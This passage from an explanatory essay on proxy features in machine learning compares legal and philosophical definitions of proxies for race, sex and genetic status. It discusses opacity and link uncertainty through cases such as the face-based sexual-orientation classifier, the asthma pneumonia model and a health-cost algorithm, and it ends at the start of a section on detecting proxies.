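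Their main example is a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a particular Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which strongly predict certain cancers. Its members are relatively likely to have a family history of these cancers. Among people with the same genetic risk, membership would probably not help the insurer predict claims, so it is a proxy for genetic information. It is probably not a proxy for race, even if most of those who pay the higher prices are Black, because membership would predict claims equally well among people of the same race.

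Hellman simplifies the example to a support group for people with a genetic disease and imagines a law that forbids life insurers to use genetic information (the US federal ban covers health insurers and employers). To illustrate the test, suppose that half of the group's members have the gene, compared with 1% of everyone else, and that 30% of people with the gene make a claim, compared with 5% of people without it.

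| | Members who claim | Non-members who claim |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.5% | 5.25% |
| People with the gene | 30% | 30% |
| People without the gene | 5% | 5% |

Members are more than three times as likely to claim, but the difference vanishes once the insurer compares people with the same genetic status.

Whether a correlation passes this test depends on the mechanism behind it. American insurers use credit records to price car and home insurance, and people on low incomes tend to have worse records. Prince and Schwarcz give two possible reasons why the records predict claims. Poorer people may claim more often for small losses, which would make a credit record partly a proxy for income. Or people who are careful with money may also be careful drivers, in which case the record would predict claims without standing in for income. They think much of the evidence supports the second explanation.

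Prince and Schwarcz also explain why a trained model finds proxies without being told to. If S carries information about T that nothing else in the data carries more directly, a model without S will reconstruct it from the remaining data. The gene for Huntington's disease is their clearest example because practically everyone with enough repeats in it develops the disease. A model without the genetic test result can use family history or visits to a support website instead. More data would make the model better at finding proxies.

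In other cases, more data can remove the benefit of inferring a social category. Young women drive more safely than young men on average, and insurers have found carefulness hard to measure, so a model that isn't given drivers' sex will use features that predict it. Sensors that record sudden braking could make those features unnecessary. Similarly, a model that selects tall workers without data on height may infer applicants' sex from the films they watch. That inference doesn't help once the model has their heights.

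### Postal codes and loans

In the mid-twentieth century, after new laws banned racial discrimination in finance, many American banks and insurers refused to serve areas where mostly Black people lived, a practice known as *redlining*. Hellman describes an unintentional version, in which a bank trains a model without data on race. The model uses postal codes to predict repayment, and Black and Latino applicants disproportionately lose access to loans.

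The table below gives invented figures for two towns. Each town has 1,000 White and 1,000 Black loan applicants spread over two postal codes, North and South. Each also has a bank that lends only in postal codes where at least 90% of borrowers repay.

| Applicants | Number | Repay in town A | Repay in town B |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, North | 900 | 95% | 95% |
| White, South | 100 | 80% | 85% |
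| Black, North | 200 | 95% | 90% |
| Black, South | 800 | 80% | 80% |
| North minus South, everyone | | 15 points | 13.5 points |
| North minus South, within each race | | 15 points | 10 points |

In both towns the bank lends to everyone in the North and nobody in the South, so it refuses 80% of Black applicants and 10% of White ones. Of the 800 Black applicants it refuses, 640 would have repaid.

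In town A, the postal code predicts repayment just as well within each race as it does overall. By Prince and Schwarcz's test, it is therefore not a proxy for race, even though the bank has rejected most of the Black applicants.

Town B is less clear. Black applicants there repay somewhat less often than White applicants in the same postal code, and controlling for race shrinks the difference between North and South from 13.5 points to 10. About a quarter of the postal code's predictive power therefore came from its link with race. Hellman attributes to Prince and Schwarcz the strict view that P is a proxy only if it predicts T *solely* through S, which would mean town B has no proxy either. Under Prince and Schwarcz's own wording, "at least in part", the postal code would be a proxy. But controlling for race will slightly change most figures in a large dataset, so the weaker wording risks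 making nearly everything a proxy again.

Prince and Schwarcz could accept the result for town A and call it ordinary disparate impact, which they also consider serious. That reply is consistent, but the choice of name matters in practice because US law recognises disparate impact claims in employment and housing, for example, while state insurance laws generally do not.

### A history of discrimination

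The figures don't show why 80% of Black applicants live in the South. If banks and landlords once kept Black families out of the North, many people would call the postal code a proxy for race regardless of repayment rates. Hellman had earlier proposed, and then criticised, a similar definition, under which P is a proxy for S if the two correlate and past discrimination or injustice explains the correlation.

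Johnson's *The Hard Proxy Problem* (2025) drops the correlation requirement. It counts a feature as a proxy for a social group if the decision-maker's use of the feature picks out the people it does because of a causal chain that began with discrimination against that group. Johnson calls the usual focus on statistical correlation "a red herring" (quoted in Hellman).

Suppose a bank drew a line around a neighbourhood in 1950 to avoid lending to its Black residents. The bank still refuses loans inside the line, but the neighbourhood now has the same racial mix as the rest of the city. A statistical test would find no correlation between race and the boundary. Johnson's account still counts the boundary as a proxy, because an act of discrimination explains why the people inside it can't borrow. Some readers may find that right because the bank never withdrew the rule, while others may find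 it odd because the rule now excludes White residents at the same rate.

The Facebook group is a harder case for this account. As Hellman points out, people with an inherited disease and their families would probably seek one another out even in a society that had never discriminated against them. By this account, membership would not be a proxy for genetic status, because no history of discrimination explains who joins, even though it is one of the clearest examples of a proxy on the statistical test.

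It is also hard to say how far back the chain may reach. Discrimination has affected where Americans live, what they earn and which schools they attend, so some chain probably leads from it to most features in a credit file. Johnson requires the discrimination to explain why the feature picks out these particular people, so a distant influence is not enough. Judging that takes historical research, because the figures for town A would be the same if its Black residents had settled in the South for some other reason.

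### Intention and the *Feeney* case

US constitutional law makes intent the test instead. Massachusetts gave veterans a lifetime preference for state civil-service jobs when most military positions were closed to women and 97.7% of veterans were men. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled that the preference would count as disparate treatment of women only if the legislature had adopted it "because of" its effect on them, not merely in spite of that effect.

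This approach handles deliberate redlining well. A bank that chooses postal codes to keep out Black customers is discriminating by race, regardless of how well the codes exclude them. The approach also distinguishes harming a group on purpose from accepting harm to it as a side effect, a moral difference that the other accounts miss.

This account fits a trained model badly, because nobody selects the model's features with a group in mind. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce error, and the engineers may never learn which features the model uses. Hellman concludes that on this account neither the Facebook example nor the unintentional redlining contains a proxy, and that machine learning would contain almost none unless someone deliberately told a program to exclude a group. Prince and Schwarcz say discrimination can also be intentional when a person learns that the model is discriminating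 and keeps using it. That is hard to reconcile with *Feeney*, since the Massachusetts legislature almost certainly knew that most veterans were men.

People can disagree about whether P is a proxy even when an institution chooses it for its correlation with S. For example, a university might favour applicants whose parents did not go to college, partly in order to admit more Black and Latino students. In July 2025 the US Attorney General, Pam Bondi, issued guidance that treats neutral criteria as unlawful proxies if an institution adopts them to advantage or disadvantage people by race. Hellman notes that existing law does not settle whether such an intention is enough to make a criterion a proxy.

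### Hellman's account

Hellman argues that each of these definitions captures something people mean by "proxy", and that no fact about the word can show which one is correct. Hellman thinks the examples that seem to decide between them actually raise the moral question of whether we should treat a decision based on P as if it were based on S. Johnson, for instance, uses the feeling that a case is morally dubious as a guide to whether it involves a proxy. If we should treat the decision as if it were based on S, it must meet the same high standard as one that is, but it is not necessarily wrong.

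What makes something a proxy depends on what the proxy is for, which Hellman illustrates with voting. Sarah can't attend her club's meeting, so she signs a form appointing Paul to vote for her. Paul is her proxy whether or not he resembles her. If the rules instead let the club's president pick the substitute, the substitute would formally be a proxy but would not serve a voting proxy's purpose, because a vote is supposed to express the member's own choice. Hellman argues that a definition of proxies for race or sex must likewise start from what discrimination is and why it is wrong.

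The main disagreement about how to define discrimination is over the word "because". Suppose Jack sincerely rejects race as a reason for hiring anyone, but he unconsciously underrates Jamal, who is Black, and hires Jane, who is White. Jack has discriminated if "because of race" means that race caused the worse treatment, but not if it means that race was his reason. Hellman takes the causal view, which allows a model to discriminate by proxy even though it has no reasons of its own.

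On why some traits deserve protection, Hellman's answer is that treating people differently by race or sex is more likely to demean them than treating them differently by, say, the first letter of their surname. A proxy for race must therefore have a causal link to race and also express something similar when people use it to exclude others. Hellman applies this as follows:

- A Wellesley degree is a proxy for sex, because people know Wellesley as a women's college and rejecting its graduates expresses much the same as rejecting women.
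- A postal code is plausibly a proxy for race in lending, because people associate such exclusions with redlining. Hellman considers this a closer case.
- Being the first in the family to attend college is not a proxy for race in admissions, even if the university chose it to increase racial diversity.

The draft assumes without argument that discrimination is wrong because of what it expresses, and much depends on that claim. Prince and Schwarcz think that laws against using accurate predictors, such as genetic test results, exist mainly to prevent bad outcomes for the people they protect. Someone who takes that view of lending will care much more that the bank refuses 80% of Black applicants than about what the refusals express. On the expressive view, whether a feature is a proxy also depends on local knowledge. The same lending model might use a proxy for race in a city where people remember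 redlining, but not in one where postal codes have no such associations.

### When a feature is part of the category

*The But-For Theory of Anti-Discrimination Law*, another law review article, proposes replacing questions of intent with the factual question of whether the outcome would have been different but for the person's protected status. For a Black applicant in the South of town A, the answer depends on what else changes when we imagine her as White. If her address stays the same, the bank still refuses her, so her race made no difference. If she instead becomes as likely to live in the North as other White applicants, her chance of refusal falls from 100% to 10%.

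Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, question whether it makes sense to change such a status while holding everything else fixed. They discuss a well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones, but within departments the gap disappeared. Women had applied more often to departments with more applicants per place. The usual causal diagram has three arrows:

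sex → department, sex → admission, department → admission

In this model, sex (S) affects department (D), and both affect admission (A), so D = f(S) and A = g(S, D). To isolate the direct effect of sex, an analyst imagines sending everyone to the same department and then switching only the sex on the form. This requires *modularity*, the assumption that one causal relationship can change while the others stay the same.

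Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the diagram treats sex as a trait that exists separately from social facts and then causes them. In their view, many of these supposed effects are *constitutive features*, which are part of what it is to be a woman or a man as a social status. For a simpler example, having property and tenants is what makes someone a landlord, so nobody can find out what difference being a landlord makes by removing that status while leaving the property and tenants in place. Similarly, if living in a poor, segregated area is part of what it is to be Black in town A, then comparing Black and White residents of the South removes part of race from the comparison. They propose diagrams of what makes up a social group, so that people can debate which uses of those features are unfair.

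For much of American history, an immigrant's right to become a citizen depended on race, and judges decided race from the kinds of features that people now call proxies. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* recounts the case of Bhagat Singh Thind, an immigrant from India. An Oregon court ruled in 1920 that he could naturalise, but the government appealed, and the appeals court asked the Supreme Court whether "a high-caste Hindu, of full Indian blood", born in Amritsar, was White. The question combined caste, religion, ancestry and birthplace, and the Court answered no. The article concludes that many proxies are historically part of race itself, which is a problem for statistical methods meant to separate race from its proxies and remove race's influence.

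Researchers who model race causally have several replies. One is that they can intervene on something narrower than race, such as what an employer believes about an applicant. For example, an experimenter can change only the name on a CV. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also criticize the usual interpretation of such studies, but the experiments do show how employers respond to the name. This approach is less useful for the bank because its model receives no sign of race that an experimenter could change.

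Modularity has to hold only between separate variables, so modellers can also bundle the features that constitute race into one variable and study the effects of the whole bundle. They then have to decide which features belong in it, which is the question Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want people to debate openly.

A further reply is that a person can easily lose some features that look constitutive and still belong to the category. A Black resident of the South who moves to the North is still Black, so the address seems to be a separate fact about that person. Defenders of the constitutive view can answer that their view concerns the group's position in a society, which one person's move does not change. Both sides may be right, the first about the individuals the bank makes decisions on and the second about the groups the table describes.

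Hellman suggests that lawyers can often avoid this dispute. For example, the law should treat an employer's refusal to hire wheelchair users as discrimination against disabled people, whether wheelchair use is a proxy for disability or part of it. This does not cover every case, because a feature could be part of race on the constitutive view and still fail Hellman's test for a proxy.

### Features without a name

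Postal codes, colleges and Facebook groups have names, so a court can ask what each one is for or how it came to be linked with race. A network may instead use a diffuse pattern, such as the information about race spread across a whole chest X-ray. Even in ordinary data, the proxy may be a combination of many weak traits, none of which would attract attention alone.

Suppose that each of a set of yes-or-no traits occurs in 55% of one group and 45% of another, equally large group, and that the traits are independent within each group. A program guesses that a person belongs to whichever group more of the traits point to.

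| Number of traits | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 100 | about 84% |
| 400 | about 98% |

Each trait's correlation with the group is only 0.1. Deleting one of the 100 traits barely changes how accurately they predict the group together, and deleting the ten that seem most suspicious lowers the accuracy only to about 83%. For this reason, Prince and Schwarcz warn that banning the obvious proxies mostly leads a model to use less obvious ones.

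Johnson made a similar point earlier about filtering out race, in *Algorithmic Bias*, and added that discouraging a model from using proxies can make it less accurate. In town A, the bank's borrowers in the North default 5% of the time. If the bank could not use postal codes or anything that stands in for them, it could not tell its applicants apart. Lending to all of them would raise the default rate to about 12%, but 720 people, Black and White, whom the bank now refuses would get loans and repay them. Statistics can't settle whether lending to them is worth the higher default rate.

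Some of the definitions are easier than others to apply to a pattern without a name. The statistical test is the easiest, because an analyst can treat the model's whole output as P and check whether it still predicts T within each race. But this gives a single result for the whole output, even if one part of the pattern tracks race and another tracks wealth. To apply Johnson's historical account, an analyst must know what the pattern consists of before tracing where it came from. For race in X-rays, the analyst would need to know whether the signal lies in patients' bodies or in how staff took the picture.

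Hellman's account has a different difficulty. A dialect has a social meaning that listeners recognise, so when a model marks people down for it, the decision may well express contempt for its speakers. A slight shift in the grey levels of an image has no such meaning, so on the expressive view it might not count as a proxy for race, however accurately it tracks race, unless what counts is the meaning of the resulting decisions, not of the feature.

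## Why this is a different problem from opacity

Opacity and reliance on proxy features often occur together, but a model can have either problem without the other. A slight shift in grey levels is hard to judge partly because nobody can read it off a network's weights. A readable model can still rely on proxy features.

*Opacity* means that people cannot follow how a model gets from its input to its output. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, uses a definition from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, under which a model is opaque to someone who cannot know all the factors relevant to its behaviour. The numbers inside a network need not be secret. Anyone with the file can print every weight and still have no idea what rule the weights add up to. Kathleen Creel, also a philosopher, separates three things that people might want to know about a model:

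- *Functional* transparency, which Duede calls algorithmic, means knowing the general rule, such as "call it pneumonia if there is a shadow on the lung".
- *Structural* transparency means knowing how the code or the weights carry out that rule.
- *Run* transparency means knowing what happened when a particular computer processed a particular image, including any fault in the software or the file.

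Duede argues that deep networks lack the first two. But even someone who had all three would still have to find out whether a shadow on the lung means pneumonia, and they could not learn that by inspecting the model.

### A checkerboard and three networks

Sullivan argues that opacity is the wrong thing to blame, starting with a model that is easy to follow. The economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard to represent two groups of residents. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest empty square. These moves repeat until no coin needs to move, and the board ends up segregated, so mild preferences about neighbours are enough to produce segregation.

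This explains how a city *could* become segregated. Explaining why a real city did requires evidence that its residents moved for that reason, and the first limited evidence came many years after the model. Until then, the model had a high degree of what Sullivan calls link uncertainty. Details of the program, such as its programming language, don't affect what the model explains about cities, so not knowing them does no harm.

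She then compares three neural networks. One separates melanoma, a skin cancer, from healthy moles in photographs. Dermatologists already use a mole's appearance to decide whether to take a biopsy, and much research links appearance to cancer. The network can therefore help a doctor explain why a mole needs a biopsy, but only for some patients, because most of its training images showed white skin.

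Researchers at Mount Sinai trained another network, Deep Patient, on the medical records of about 700,000 people. It predicts 78 conditions, including schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict. Yet it had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. The researchers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the number of tests did not distinguish the patients who would develop it. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the model partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. Its predictions suggest hypotheses about disease that clinical trials or long-term studies would have to confirm.

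The last network guesses sexual orientation from photographs of faces, and here the evidence for a link is weakest. Sullivan's argument runs as follows:

1. The three networks are about equally opaque.
2. They differ greatly in how much they help people understand their subjects.
3. Something other than opacity must therefore explain the difference, and link uncertainty fits.

The argument shows that opacity does not explain the difference between the networks, but opacity could still limit all three by the same amount. Sullivan also allows that people could learn very little from a model in the extreme case where they knew only its inputs and outputs, and nothing about its training or general method.

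The melanoma example also assumes that the network uses the mole's appearance. Research shows that this appearance is evidence of cancer, but not that the network relies on it. If doctors had placed a ruler beside every mole they already found suspicious, a network could learn to recognise rulers, and the research on moles would be irrelevant to it. A complete link therefore has to connect the model to the feature it uses, and that feature to the disease.

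### Sexual orientation from photographs

Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski published the face study in 2018. They collected 35,326 photographs of white Americans from public profiles on a dating website, where users had stated their orientation. Half the people were gay and half were straight. They reused VGG-Face, a network built to recognise the same person in different photographs, and trained a classifier on its features. They also built a model that received only the positions of facial landmarks, such as the eyes, the nose and the outline of the face. Leuner (2018) reports their main results as AUCs in *A Replication Study*.

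| Judge | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited online | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Network, one photograph per person | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Network, five photographs per person | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Landmarks only, five photographs | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Outline of the face only | 0.75 | 0.63 |

Even with an AUC of 0.91, the network could be wrong about most of the men it picked out of a crowd as gay, so the AUC does not mean 91% accuracy at this task. Suppose that 50 men in a group of 1,000 are gay, and that the scores for gay and straight men are normally distributed with equal spread. A threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the straight men would flag about 37 of the 50 gay men and 95 straight men.

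Wang and Kosinski read the results as strong support for the *prenatal hormone theory*, which holds that same-sex orientation comes from unusually low exposure to androgens (male hormones) before birth in boys and unusually high exposure in girls. Since the same hormones shape the face, the theory predicts that gay men will on average have more feminine faces, with smaller jaws and longer noses, and lesbians more masculine ones. Averaged images of the faces that the classifier scored as most typical seemed to match these predictions. The researchers accepted that grooming played some part, but argued that people cannot easily change the outline of their face.

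### Makeup, glasses and the camera

In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell proposed instead that the visible differences come from how people present themselves. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about their appearance, habits and orientation, then tried to tell lesbians from straight women using the answers alone. The scores below are AUCs, written as percentages.

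| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Height | 51% |
| Eyeshadow | 63% |
| Eyeshadow and six other questions, on makeup, lipstick, hair length, glasses and outdoor work | 70% |
| Wang and Kosinski's network, one photograph | 71% |

By the formula for a yes-or-no cue, a score of 63% means the share of women who wear eyeshadow differed by about 26 percentage points between the groups. The essay gives no corresponding score for men, for whom the network did better.

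The survey also offered ordinary explanations for differences that Wang and Kosinski had connected with hormones. They had suggested that gay men's fainter beards might reflect low androgen exposure. In the survey, straight men under 31 were 75% more likely than their same-sex-attracted peers to have a beard, goatee or moustache, but there was no such gap among men in their forties. Fashion explains this age difference more easily than prenatal hormones do. Wang and Kosinski had also connected straight men's darker skin with testosterone, but the survey found that straight men were 29% more likely to work outdoors.

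The outline of the face is harder to explain by grooming, but it can change with the camera angle. A photograph taken from slightly below makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest that straight men tend to hold the camera low and straight women tend to hold it high. As evidence, they note that the nostrils are more visible in the averaged faces of straight men than in those of gay men. VGG-Face was supposed to ignore pose and expression, yet a classifier trained on its output could separate smiling from neutral faces 92% of the time and identified without error which of 576 faces were turned to the right.

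Wang and Kosinski replied that their classifier also worked on photographs of openly gay men from Facebook, so it could not depend on the habits of a dating site. But people choose their own pictures on both sites. In an earlier experiment, human judges' accuracy at recognising gay men fell from about 58% to 52% when they saw pictures that friends had posted instead. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also cite several studies in which people did no better than chance when researchers standardised lighting, pose, glasses and makeup. Testing the classifier on standardised photographs would be far more informative than testing it on photographs from another website.

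The survey shows that presentation carries enough information to match the network's performance on women, but not that the network used it. Heat maps made by the study's own researchers are better evidence. According to Sullivan's *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, they showed that the classifier put a lot of weight on makeup and hairstyle.

### Twenty-five pixels

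Leuner repeated the study with 20,910 photographs from dating sites, this time including people from many countries. The table gives AUCs for one photograph per person.

| Model | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Features from a face-recognition network | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Facial landmarks only | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Photograph blurred to 5 × 5 pixels | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The most surprising result is in the last row, where a grid of 25 coloured squares predicted orientation as well as the landmarks did, despite showing almost nothing of a jaw or a nose. Brightness and colour must therefore carry a good deal of information. Leuner lists possible sources, including makeup, real differences in skin, studio lighting, different phones, and the way different websites compress their images. A compression artefact would be a proxy feature unrelated to anyone's face or habits.

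The facial outline, central to the hormone argument, was one of the weakest predictors among the landmarks in the new data, and the weakest for women. Predictions were also better for women than for men, reversing the earlier result. The two collections contain different populations, so these differences do not refute the theory, but a biological trace ought to be more stable across populations.

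Leuner also tested the rival explanations and concluded that camera angle, glasses and facial hair do not individually account for the result. This seems right, though some of the tests were weaker than they look. None of the three head angles had a correlation with orientation above 0.16, but Leuner tested them only one at a time. Balancing the men's photographs for glasses barely changed the AUC, but this was inevitable because 20% of both gay and straight men wore them. Among women the difference was large (20% of lesbians and 4% of straight women), but there were too few photographs for the same test. Facial hair rates differed between the groups of men (57% and 44%), but that gap alone gives an AUC of only about 0.57, so removing it could not have lowered the model's AUC much.

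Leuner then ran the models on portraits in which the three critics had posed once to look stereotypically straight and once to look stereotypically gay. No model's prediction changed for any of them. But three people is a very small sample, and a network built to recognise a person despite new glasses or a new angle should give similar results for both portraits anyway. Leuner leaves open how much of the prediction comes from the shape of the face and how much from presentation.

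Suppose someone read every weight in the network and found that the classifier relied on the jaw. The hormone theory would still not follow. Calling Bullshit's *Machine learning about sexual orientation?* (2017), a case study from a course on misleading uses of data, accepts that the classifier works as reported and objects only to the conclusions. Genes or the environment after birth could affect both faces and orientation without any role for hormones. Orientation might also affect the face, through diet and exercise. The study was also a weak test of the theory, since supporters could have explained a negative result by saying that the hormones mostly affect behaviour.

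The same case study questions the claim that the network detects features in faces that people cannot. The network had trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the human judges had no practice. People may notice a baseball cap, a beard and a piercing but be bad at combining them into a probability.

How much it matters which features the classifier relies on depends on how the result is used. Kosinski presented the work partly as a warning that governments could use such tools against gay people. For that warning, it makes little difference whether the classifier relies on jaws or eyeshadow, because either could expose someone. The difference matters more for the hormone theory, which requires a link between sexual orientation and facial structure.

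### Readable models with the same fault

In the 1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. As Sullivan, in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, describes the case, a neural network predicted deaths accurately but rated patients with asthma as low risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospitals knew this and treated these patients more intensively, so more of them survived:

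asthma → intensive treatment → survival

The network was a poor guide to treatment because a doctor who sent "low-risk" asthma patients home would remove the care that had kept their risk low. In a hypothetical example, 5% of asthma patients die with intensive treatment, 20% would die without it, and 10% of other patients die. A model that predicts a 5% risk for asthma patients matches the records exactly. But if a hospital uses that prediction to send 1,000 of them home, 200 will die instead of 50.

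The fault does not depend on the kind of model. Caruana and colleagues (2015) recount that a rule-learning program in the same project learned a readable rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors could spot the problem by reading the rule, but only because they knew how hospitals treated asthma, which the rule did not mention.

An algorithm used by a health programme in the United States had a similar fault in its target. It scored patients so that those with the greatest needs could get extra care, but it used the cost of care as a stand-in for need. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (Smart and Kasirzadeh, 2024) summarises the 2019 finding by Obermeyer and colleagues that care for Black patients cost on average $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than White patients with the same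 score.

Even a model that predicts next year's cost will equal this year's would have this fault. If the programme accepts anyone with a predicted cost above $7,000, it will accept a patient who cost $8,000 this year and reject one with the same conditions who had less access to care and cost $6,200. Anyone can understand this model, and it may predict costs quite well.

*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes causal transparency from causal reliability. A model is *causally transparent* to a person who can understand the causal structure of its decisions. It is *causally reliable* if that structure is consistent with the causal mechanisms of what it models. The paper's example is a model that decides whether a coloured digit is odd or even by first estimating two named concepts, the number and the colour, and then using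 both to answer. The model is transparent because a person can see that colour affects the answer, but it is not reliable because colour has nothing to do with whether a number is odd.

Opacity and proxy features can therefore occur in any combination:

| | Evidence supports the link | The model rests on a proxy |
|---|---|---|
| **People can follow the model** | A rule that finds odd numbers from the digit alone | The asthma rule; the one-line cost rule; the rule that uses colour |
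| **People cannot follow the model** | The melanoma network, for white skin | The face network, when people use it to study hormones |

The melanoma network belongs in its cell only if it really does use the appearance of the mole.

De Felice and colleagues also tried to build models that are both transparent and reliable. In their *concept bottleneck model*, a neural network estimates named concepts and a readable formula makes predictions from them. They added a causal diagram that limits which concepts may affect which. In one test, all the odd digits in the training images were green. An algorithm that searched the data for causes drew a link from colour to oddness, and a language model with access to background documents then removed it. The correction had to come from outside the data, as Sullivan's account would predict.

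Yet the corrected model still failed when the researchers made the even digits green instead. The diagram no longer let colour affect the answer directly, but the underlying network had learned to use colour when estimating the number. When the researchers replaced its estimates with the true numbers, accuracy rose to about 90%, a larger gain than the other models showed. So a concept labelled "number" may itself rest on a proxy, and a readable formula built on it can make the whole model look sounder than it is.

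Causal reliability matters less when the aim is only to predict. De Felice and colleagues worry that a model that diagnoses lung cancer from both smoking and a cough could suggest that treating the cough would reduce the risk of cancer. But a cough is still good evidence for the diagnosis.

### What looking inside can add

Opacity hides proxy features, which is an objection to separating the two problems. People could see the rule about asthma without investigating, whereas a network can contain the same rule for years without anyone noticing. Sullivan accepts much of this. She cites the husky experiment as a case where an explanation tool can expose a proxy and show that a model is unsuitable. She claims that people need only this kind of general knowledge about a model, not an account of every weight.

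Evidence about the inside of a model can settle which features it uses, as the heat maps of makeup and hair suggest, but it doesn't help show how those features relate to the world. Better tools for reading networks will therefore make proxies easier to find, but someone will still need to know about hospital treatment, camera angles or hormones to recognise them as proxies.

The philosophers Michael Tamir and Elay Shech challenged Sullivan's account in 2022. They agree that some details of a model do not matter, just as the colour of the ink does not matter on a map. But they want to distinguish these implementation details from those that are part of what the model represents, such as which stations a subway map connects. Sullivan replies that whether a detail matters always depends on what someone is trying to understand. A traveller needs the right connections but does not need to know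 how a program worked them out. The programming language, usually irrelevant, matters to an engineer who wants to know why the program fails in use.

Tamir and Shech also divide link uncertainty into doubt about whether the data and the model represent the intended target at all, and doubt about whether evidence connects them to it. Sullivan largely welcomes this distinction, and the asthma case shows why it is useful. The connection between asthma and survival was real, but it represented patients' risk under treatment, while doctors wanted to know who needed treatment.

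The deeper disagreement is about what people can learn from models. Tamir and Shech propose that a machine-learning model helps people understand how the features in its data are related, and that nobody should expect it to explain why a feature is predictive. Sullivan answers that scientists study those relationships to learn about something else. In her view, a model suggests possible explanations, which other research then has to confirm. Her description fits scientific practice better, since Wang and Kosinski were not interested in dating-site photographs for their own sake. But Tamir and Shech's stricter view would have been a useful constraint on that study, because it rules out drawing conclusions about hormones from photographs.

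Sullivan later asked for more transparency where a mistake would do serious harm. Philosophers of science call this *inductive risk*. The worse the consequences of wrongly accepting a claim, the more evidence people should want for it. People have used theories that faces reveal character to justify racism and eugenics, and gay people face discrimination in much of the world, so the face study should need very strong evidence, much more than a classifier for handwritten digits.

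In her view, researchers need stronger outside evidence when the stakes are high, including better data. For instance, studies of racial bias in American police stops often rely on the officer's impression of the driver's race, and errors in that record could hide real bias. Researchers also need more certainty about what the model uses, even if the more reliable methods take more computing power. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further and argues that nobody should use opaque models for high-stakes decisions. Rudin's proposal would remove one source of error, but it would still allow the cost rule, which isn't opaque.

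### When the heat map marks the whole image

A *heat map*, or saliency map, colours each part of an image by how much it affects the model's output. It works best when the proxy has a place of its own, like a metal token in the corner of an X-ray. Many proxies do not. Suppose that a model's score is simply the average brightness of an image with n pixels:

score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)/n

If a model's score is the average brightness of an X-ray's n pixels, changing any one pixel by a given amount changes the score by 1/n of that amount, so a map of these effects has the same colour everywhere. The map would look the same whether the brightness came from the machine's exposure setting or from a disease that clouds both lungs, so it can't show whether the model is good or useless. It also doesn't show that brightness is the feature, since a model that responds to a fine texture across the image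 could produce much the same map.

The skin in the face study raises the same difficulty. A heat map that marked the whole face would not show whether the cause was testosterone, outdoor work, makeup, lighting or phone software, because all of them affect the same pixels. To tell them apart, someone would have to photograph the same people under the same light, or find out who works outdoors.

Maps that mark a small area can mislead too. Duede discusses a map for a photograph of an eagle that highlights the beak, the eyes and the white head. The map shows only which regions affect the output for this image, which isn't enough to support the natural conclusion that the network has learned what an eagle looks like. It does not show what the network computes from those regions, and parts of the network that stay inactive may matter as much as the active ones. Sullivan adds, citing Rudin, that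 a map can look the same for several different classes. If the maps for "husky" and "wolf" both mark the animal, neither explains why the model output one label rather than the other.

Duede describes how researchers often slip from *model-directed* interpretation, which concerns how a model reaches its outputs, to *world-directed* interpretation, which concerns the thing the model is about. In one study, materials scientists found that an early layer of a network grouped chemical elements much as the periodic table does, and concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of the field. Duede thinks that such patterns do not justify the conclusion. Those researchers could at least compare the groupings with the periodic table, whereas Wang and Kosinski had no comparable independent standard for the link between faces and hormones.

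### Explanations that include society

Sometimes people know exactly which feature a model uses and still cannot explain its results without describing the society around it. Smart and Kasirzadeh borrow an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance that a class of 50 will receive one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful exam and gets the A. Her exam alone does not explain the grade, because a second exam just as good could not also have earned an A. The explanation has to include the grading rule and how the other students did.

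They apply the idea to an imaginary hiring model that subtracts 0.1 points for each year of a career break. In their example, 40% of the women have had breaks, averaging 2.5 years, compared with 10% of the men, averaging one year. The average penalty is then 0.10 points for women and 0.01 for men. An explanation tool would correctly show that the breaks lowered the scores. But nothing in the model explains why the breaks fall mostly on women, which is a question about who looks after children.

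In the health-cost case, too, a tool that explains the model can identify cost as the important quantity, but cost seems reasonable for a health programme to use. It looks unreasonable only to someone who knows that Black patients in the United States have had less access to care, so a low bill may mean untreated illness. That knowledge also changes the remedy. A developer who sees only an inaccurate score might collect more cost data, which would reproduce the error more precisely, whereas Obermeyer and colleagues recommended changing the label.

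Smart and Kasirzadeh do not think every model needs such an explanation, and a tool for telling cats from dogs presumably does not. Social explanations also need their own evidence, because they can be plausible but as poorly supported as hormonal ones. In their own survey, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that straight men more often work outdoors, but they warn against concluding that straight men are "just more outdoorsy".

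## How proxy features are detected and removed

Researchers can test whether a model relies on a proxy feature by changing the test data, the input or the training and checking how the output responds. The tests differ mainly in what they require, from a few unusual test cases to the labels and computing power to train a model more than a hundred times.

### Test data that break the correlation

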